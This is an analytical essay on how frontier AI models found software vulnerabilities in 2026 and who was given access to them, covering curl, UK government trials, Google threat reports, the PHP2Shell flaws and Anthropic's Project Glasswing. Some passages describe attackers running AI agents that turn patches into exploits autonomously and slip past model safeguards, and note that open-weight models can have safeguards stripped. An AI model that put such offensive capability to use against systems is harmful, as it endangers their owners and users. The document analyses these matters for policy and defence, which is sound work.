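Some of the best evidence on report quality comes from curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the outcomes of the reports he receives. At the start of 2026 he was still complaining about terrible AI-written bug reports, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

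In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) stressed that Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability in curl. According to Epoch AI, its severity was low, and four other reports were false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

curl was an especially hard test, because it is one of the most heavily audited projects in the world and several AI scanners had already searched it. Whichever tool goes last can find only what the others left. Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier models had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

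The next search casts some doubt on that. In the autumn, curl joined OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects, and on 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports at once. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
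| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report in the last row recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the very flaw it warned about.

The scanner's precision depends on what counts as correct:

- Reports that identified a real problem = 41 / 45 ≈ 91%
- Reports that identified a vulnerability = 5 / 45 ≈ 11%

Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they call bugs vulnerabilities far too often. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Part of the difference is that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

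The verdicts also show that "within one severity level" can be a loose standard. The scanner rated one report medium and 44 low. The maintainers lowered the medium one to low and rejected 40 of the others. If "no vulnerability" counts as the level below low, the scanner was within one level on all 45 reports.

Mythos Preview had missed at least one of the five confirmed flaws, unless programmers had introduced all of them since May. By late autumn 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and at most six came from these two searches. A scan that found few flaws therefore didn't mean that curl had few left.

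The reports also created a lot of work. Stenberg found them much too long, even when the problem was simple. A few of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

### A month of searching government code

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes weekly sessions held by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their own organisations' published code. Over a month, the teams identified 407 problems. They fixed all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

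Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the cost of the staff who built the tools and checked the results, which was probably far higher. Some of the problems were already known and had protections in place.

One team combined models with older tools, much as the filters for static analysers do. It ran Semgrep and other scanners first, then gave their ranked results to a model as leads. In further steps, models combined separate findings into possible attacks and checked whether they would work. According to the case study, models can trace flaws from one service to another and connect business rules with technical details, which traditional scanners can't do. The study doesn't count the scanners' findings separately, so it is unclear how many of the 407 they would have found alone.

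The teams concluded that the procedure mattered more than which leading model they used. This fits Epoch AI's view that several models were already good at finding flaws, although the centre compared the approaches informally.

### Google's count of disclosed flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers vulnerabilities across the industry. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026).

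AI is unlikely to explain all of this. A few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the disclosures. According to US government figures cited by Greig, yearly submissions to the national vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so the growth began well before Mythos Preview.

Google also compared the flaws that it thinks people found with AI with all the others. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the shares in each group. The "high or above" row is what remains after subtracting the other two ratings:

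| | Probably found with AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk or above | 3% | 3% |
| Could let an attacker run their own code remotely | 50% | 26% |

The flaws in the AI group were more serious on average, but only because more of them were medium instead of low risk; the share rated most serious was about the same. Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers tend to point their agents at critical systems instead of scanning broadly. People who searched the same systems by hand might also have found more serious flaws.

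Another weakness of the comparison is that public records often don't show whether someone used AI. Google acknowledges that it undercounts AI discoveries, so the "other" column must include some.

High-risk disclosures rose by 167%, from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Most of that increase would have happened even if the mix of flaws hadn't changed:

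expected in August = 131 × (10,740 / 5,045) ≈ 279

A shift towards more dangerous flaws might explain the remaining 71 or so. Google attributes the rise to more vendors being affected and to some vendors disclosing many flaws at once.

### How to read a count of flaws

Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, compared with 22 in earlier tests with Claude Opus. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that nobody had disclosed the severity of the 271, while 14 of the earlier 22 were high-severity. Mythos Preview may therefore have found many more high-severity flaws than Claude Opus, or mostly minor ones.

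The earlier figure also depends on what is counted. The 22 vulnerabilities and the 112 confirmed bugs that Anthropic reported appear to come from the same project, so a headline could use either number, although one is about five times the other.

Duplicates cause a similar problem. If one faulty function in the online shop's code is used on ten pages, a tool could report one flaw or ten. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. Separate groups can also find the same flaw. Stenberg suspects that if Anthropic hadn't scanned curl, somebody else with a good model would have reported the same problems. If he is right, the scan led to earlier fixes but few additional discoveries.

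Differences in effort are harder to correct for. Suppose one team spends $20,000 on a new model and finds 40 flaws, while another spends $5,000 on an older tool and finds 20. The older tool cost $250 per flaw and the new model $500. But the second team couldn't expect to find 80 flaws for $20,000, because teams usually find the easiest ones first. Only a test with equal budgets would show which was better value.

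A direct comparison would run the new model, an older model, a fuzzer and a static analyser on the same version of the code. Maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which tool produced them, and researchers would count the confirmed flaws that only one tool found. Nobody seems to have done this for widely used software. DARPA's contest came close, but no team relied on older tools alone.

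Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until somebody fixes it. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* argues that the main danger now is that AI overwhelms maintainers with plausible reports, rather than that it can't find bugs. It suggests asking whether independent maintainers confirmed the findings and whether the fixes reached an official release. These are good questions, though AISLE has an interest in them because its own record with OpenSSL looks strong by that standard.

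### What people still do better

Stenberg thinks human reports are easier to read. He also thinks they are more likely to matter, because users usually report something that went wrong while they were using curl, whereas a model tends to find problems no user has run into. This is a fair point about ordinary bugs but a weaker one about security, since an attacker may deliberately create a situation that no normal user would. Stenberg has to deal with the reports, so he has good reason to care about their length, but he isn't selling a rival scanner.

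The UK government teams found that the best results still depended heavily on people breaking down the problem and recognising the wider context. Agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, so the teams had to choose their targets carefully and filter out weak reports. The centre that ran the trial is promoting AI for cyber defence and plans to extend the trial to more departments, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much human help the models need.

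A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that once everyone has these models, human expertise will be what sets organisations apart. It also calls for a well-educated cyber workforce.

Stenberg and the government teams say people are better mostly at deciding where to look, which findings matter and how to fix them. They don't claim that people would have found more flaws in the same time. Anthropic still relies on people for some of this work, but Carlini and colleagues say the company may eventually have to relax its rule that a person checks every report before it goes out.

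## How attackers use the same abilities, and who is given access

The ability to find flaws is dual use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. If a language model reports the missing check on the online shop's order page, a developer can add the check, but an attacker can use the same report to collect other customers' orders. AI companies therefore have to decide who may use their most capable models, and in 2026 they tried several approaches.

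### Who has the flaw first

The shop runs on its owner's servers, so a fix protects every customer as soon as the developers install it. But for most widely used software, the maintainers publish a fix (a patch), and thousands of other people then have to install it. The patch also helps attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. Once a flaw is public, it is called an n-day instead of a zero-day.

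How long a site is exposed to an n-day depends on two dates:

exposure = day the site installs the fix − day an attacker has a working exploit

Suppose a site installs a patch 14 days after its release. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the site is never exposed. If a language model lets them do it in one day, the site is exposed for 13 days. AI can therefore make people less safe without finding any new flaws. It can also make them safer if maintainers use it to find a flaw and users install the fix before any attacker knows of the flaw.

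Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maintainers a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). This works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and that becomes less likely as more people search the same code with similar models.

### What attackers have done with AI

Google publishes the most regular public accounts of misuse. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. It also reported the first case that Google knows of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's early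 discovery may have prevented that.

By September, Google knew of a case in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then plan and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, in its title. This is his assumption, as Google has not counted how many attackers use AI.

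At that point Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, but in the November edition Google Threat Intelligence Group says agentic attacks have crossed "a significant threshold". *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the group's main example, a program that Google found on an exposed server. The program watched for patches to popular web applications, used several language models to turn them into exploits, and ran the exploits without human approval. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

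The server also held data stolen from victims and tools for more ordinary break-ins, such as password guessing, so it is unclear how many victims the attackers breached with the AI-written exploits. Attackers were turning patches into exploits long before language models existed, but a program can now do it continuously without a human operator.

Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to study patches than to look for zero-days, because a patch changes only a limited amount of code. In August, after two flaws in PaperCut, a print management system, became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Riley reports that four days after disclosure, a criminal campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. Other attackers had already used the flaws as zero-days, causing some of the harm before any patch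 existed.

When attackers let agents run fully autonomously, the agents leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. Google's examples may therefore not be typical, because it is more likely to find careless attackers than careful ones. Google also sells security services, which gives it a commercial interest in making the threat look worrying.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

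Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to help audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, they reported two critical flaws to its maintainers, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Up to this point, AI was helping defenders, as its supporters hope it will.

Then word of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready. OffSeq runs decoy servers to record attacks, and its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request to about 16 hours before the patch of 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other companies saw attempts as early as 17 October. The companies were watching different servers, so the two dates don't conflict.

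When the maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, attackers were already probing servers, Arghire (2026) reported that day in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit servers before the fixes were applied. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and Japanese banks went offline.

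The attacks mostly failed at first. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a day later, operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined in and researchers had shown a way around one of the standard protections, but there was still no confirmed break-in.

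By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The next day, *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) described mass patching around the world.

Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that attackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government. If that report is right, the flaws caused serious harm, but to a few chosen targets rather than the web at large.

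These reports establish only that the people who found the flaws used AI, although the case is often described as a race between AIs. The flaws were hard to exploit and many sites patched quickly, and either could explain why the web suffered so little harm. A simpler flaw that leaked in the same way might have done much more damage. Restricting access to the best models wouldn't have helped with the leak, because once other people knew about the flaws, they didn't need a model to find them.

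### Have attackers used threat modelling?

All of this misuse involves flaws in built systems, or break-ins that use them. None of these accounts describes an attacker using a language model for threat modelling. The closest case is the six-hour theft of login details, in which agents planned part of the operation. But they were planning an attack from inside a system they had already entered, not working through a data flow diagram.

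Misuse is likely to be less common at this level, because an attacker rarely has the shop's design documents and any textbook has a general list of threats to online shops. Neither the documents nor the list would show that this shop's order page lacks its check.

The lack of reports of attackers using language models for threat modelling is only weak evidence that they don't. A request to list the threats to an online shop looks the same whether it comes from the shop's architect or from a thief, so an AI company would have little reason to flag it. Theft of a finished threat model may be the more practical risk. A document that lists the shop's unsolved problems in order of priority, with an attack tree for each, would save an attacker a lot of work.

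### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access through Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Its twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 unnamed organisations that maintain critical software. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed on 2 June.

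Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all of its models. Independent researchers didn't get access either.

The main argument for this approach is that a few companies make the operating systems, browsers and network equipment that nearly everyone uses. If they find and fix the flaws in their products first, they protect far more people than the same number of ordinary customers could. Mosk recounts that the governor of the Bank of England warned the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

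One objection is that a private company decided whose software would be safer, and the public doesn't know most of the names on its list. The online shop's developers had no chance of being included. Another objection is that excluding Chinese firms affects their customers in other countries. Two Chinese router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for a large share of the known flaws in Chinese products, and botnets exploit flaws in such routers at scale. It isn't obvious that leaving those flaws unfixed benefits anyone outside China. However, Chinese rules require vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so giving Chinese firms a better tool could also give the Chinese state more unpublished flaws.

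### What changed at the firms with access

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the programme as a natural experiment. He collected all 176,384 vulnerabilities listed in the international catalogue from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He compared 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before the launch and the six months after.

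The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. It assumes that without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate. For a firm that publishes N vulnerabilities in a month, the model is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Microsoft being larger than a router maker, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms. β was 0.784, and e^0.784 − 1 ≈ 1.19, so disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month on top of the previous 29.

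Mosk also added nine Russian firms to the comparison, but this was a very weak test. Few Russian vendors publish in the international catalogue, so the nine firms contributed only ten vulnerabilities and did not change the estimate.

The extra flaws included serious ones, as high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks like the shop's, roughly doubled. This second increase is encouraging because the examples Anthropic published in April were mainly memory errors.

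Vendors and the teams that pass fixes on to Linux users fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. However, this covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and published. Anthropic said its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still secret, so there may be a large hidden backlog.

The programme also affected the independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. They stayed in the market, so part of the benefit may have spread to firms without access. However, their reports about the partners' code had probably begun to decline before the launch. The change is also small for any one person, at about one fewer report every two years among researchers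 who had done most of their work on that code.

### Was it the model?

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison. Converting the published estimates to percentages gives:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 119% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | About 90% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
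| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was a year earlier | −3% |

The last row shows that Mosk found no effect when he applied the method to a year without a launch, so the partners weren't already pulling away from the Chinese firms.

The third row matters more because it accounts for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before the launch. Chinese firms were barred from all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview. Adjusting for the Opus release lowers the estimated effect of Mythos Preview from 119% to 63%. The true figure may be higher, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and this adjustment attributes the March increase to Opus. The estimate hardly changes in a version of the statistical model that uses total counts instead of each firm's proportional change.

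OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, did about as well as Mythos Preview in the UK government's tests, and Chinese firms couldn't use it either. The comparison with China is therefore better evidence about access to the leading American models in general than about access to one restricted model.

The 40% figure is worth taking seriously because the 26 non-Chinese firms could use most of those models. It is probably too low, though, because the period covers only the first two months, when the gap with the Chinese firms was smaller. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 unnamed organisations that had access from the start.

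The average partner's own staff were credited with finding 32 flaws a month, up from about 4, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But they account for only about a third of the overall increase. People with no stated employer, who presumably didn't have Mythos Preview, found about 33 flaws a month in the same firms' products, up from about 11. Something besides the restricted model clearly contributed, possibly better public models or more attention to famous products. From June, outsiders could also use Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model of the same class.

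The partners may also have searched harder, because they had free credits and a company that joins a prominent security programme has reason to assign more staff. The study measures the combined effect of the model, the credits and any extra effort, and can't separate the model's contribution from the rest.

### Fewer attacks, or a longer list?

Mosk's most striking result is that the share of the partners' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds. His estimates for two periods and two comparison groups look like this:

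| Exploited within | Compared with | Share before the launch | Change, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Chinese firms | 1.4% | −0.9 | Yes |
| Three months | Chinese firms | 1.7% | −0.8 | No |
| One month | Large non-Chinese firms | 1.6% | −0.6 | No |
| Three months | Large non-Chinese firms | 1.9% | −1.2 | Yes |

All four estimates are negative, but each of the two comparisons is statistically significant over only one of the two periods, and that period differs between them. Mosk himself calls the decline suggestive. Exploitation is rare, and in the main comparison only eight flaws in Chinese products were exploited within three months, against 59 in the partners' products.

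A falling share also doesn't mean fewer attacks. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, at about 6.5 a month for all 13 firms together. Before the launch, those firms published about 377 vulnerabilities a month. If that number doubles and the attackers do exactly what they did before, the share halves:

- Before: 6.5 / 377 ≈ 1.7%
- After: 6.5 / 754 ≈ 0.9%

Most of the fall was in zero-days, and the larger number of listed flaws again explains much of it. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody is already using it in an attack. Attackers usually haven't yet used a flaw that a model finds by reading code, so adding many such flaws lowers the share of zero-days even if their number stays the same.

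Publishing many more flaws didn't lead to a visible wave of attacks on them, which was a reasonable fear, but this doesn't show that attacks fell. Even the absence of a wave is uncertain, because the published estimate for exploitation within three months is compatible with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. According to the paper's summary, AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. This is literally true of the added flaws, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have found them.

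Any real reduction in zero-days may take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of those they used in 2026 before the launch. Mosk can repeat the analysis over longer periods as the records grow. The records don't show whether users installed the fixes.

### Safeguards for the public, fewer limits for vetted users

Anthropic's second answer was to release similar models to everyone, with restrictions. In June 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

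OpenAI does something similar. Mosk notes that both companies restrict high-risk uses in their public models and offer less restricted versions to security professionals they have vetted.

This arrangement reaches far more defenders than Glasswing did. The online shop's two developers can ask Fable to review their checkout, and they need the help more than Microsoft does because they have no security team. It also avoids having one company choose the few organisations that get access.

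A safeguard has to judge a request without knowing who is asking. Both a maintainer and an attacker might ask a model to "find the flaws in this code." Strict safeguards therefore block honest work, which is one reason Levi and colleagues gave for training their own security models. Looser safeguards let attackers through. The attack program that Google found in November was connected to several frontier models, so whatever safeguards those models had did not stop its operator. Without published figures from the companies, it is hard to say how often current safeguards block honest users or miss dishonest ones.

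Vetting deals with part of this problem, because the company knows who the user is and can withdraw access. But it suits people with an employer and a job title. In Mosk's data, individuals with no stated affiliation found 53% of all published vulnerabilities, while vendors' own teams were credited with 4%. The second figure is too low, since vendors often don't credit their staff. A scheme that accepts only organisations would exclude many of the people who have found vulnerabilities. A wider scheme would have to check thousands of individuals, some known only by an online nickname, and one stolen or misused account would be enough to give an attacker the unrestricted model.

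### Six or seven months

Both approaches depend on the developer keeping control of the model, which isn't possible with an open-weight model because anyone can download and run it. The developer can't see users' requests or close their accounts, and users can alter the model to remove its safeguards. Attackers already use such models to some extent, since the program that Google found also ran on models hosted locally.

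In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind American ones. If Epoch AI's estimate applies to Mythos Preview, anyone could have had a comparable model by October or November 2026.

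It may take longer in this case because the lag is an average and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly in exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4 on a US government test of exploit writing, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

Restricting a model gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how much they fix. The 13 partners published roughly 470 extra vulnerabilities a month on the study's main estimate, or about 1,100 on a simple before-and-after count. At those rates, publishing 10,000 serious flaws would take between nine and 21 months, which is longer than the lag. This calculation is crude, because the 10,000 include flaws in other people's software and the pace of publication rose over the summer. Still, it suggests that a developer considering a restricted release should spend at least as much on helping maintainers fix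 flaws as on finding more of them. At the launch, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with $100 million in credits for using the model.

The short lag is also the best argument against relying on restriction. If attackers will have a similar model within a year, small firms and independent researchers who are denied access have less time to prepare. Supporters of restriction can reply that six months is a long time for a company like Microsoft or Google, whose products update themselves on most users' machines. A six-month head start is much less useful for software that people update by hand. Arghire notes that many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP when the October attacks began.
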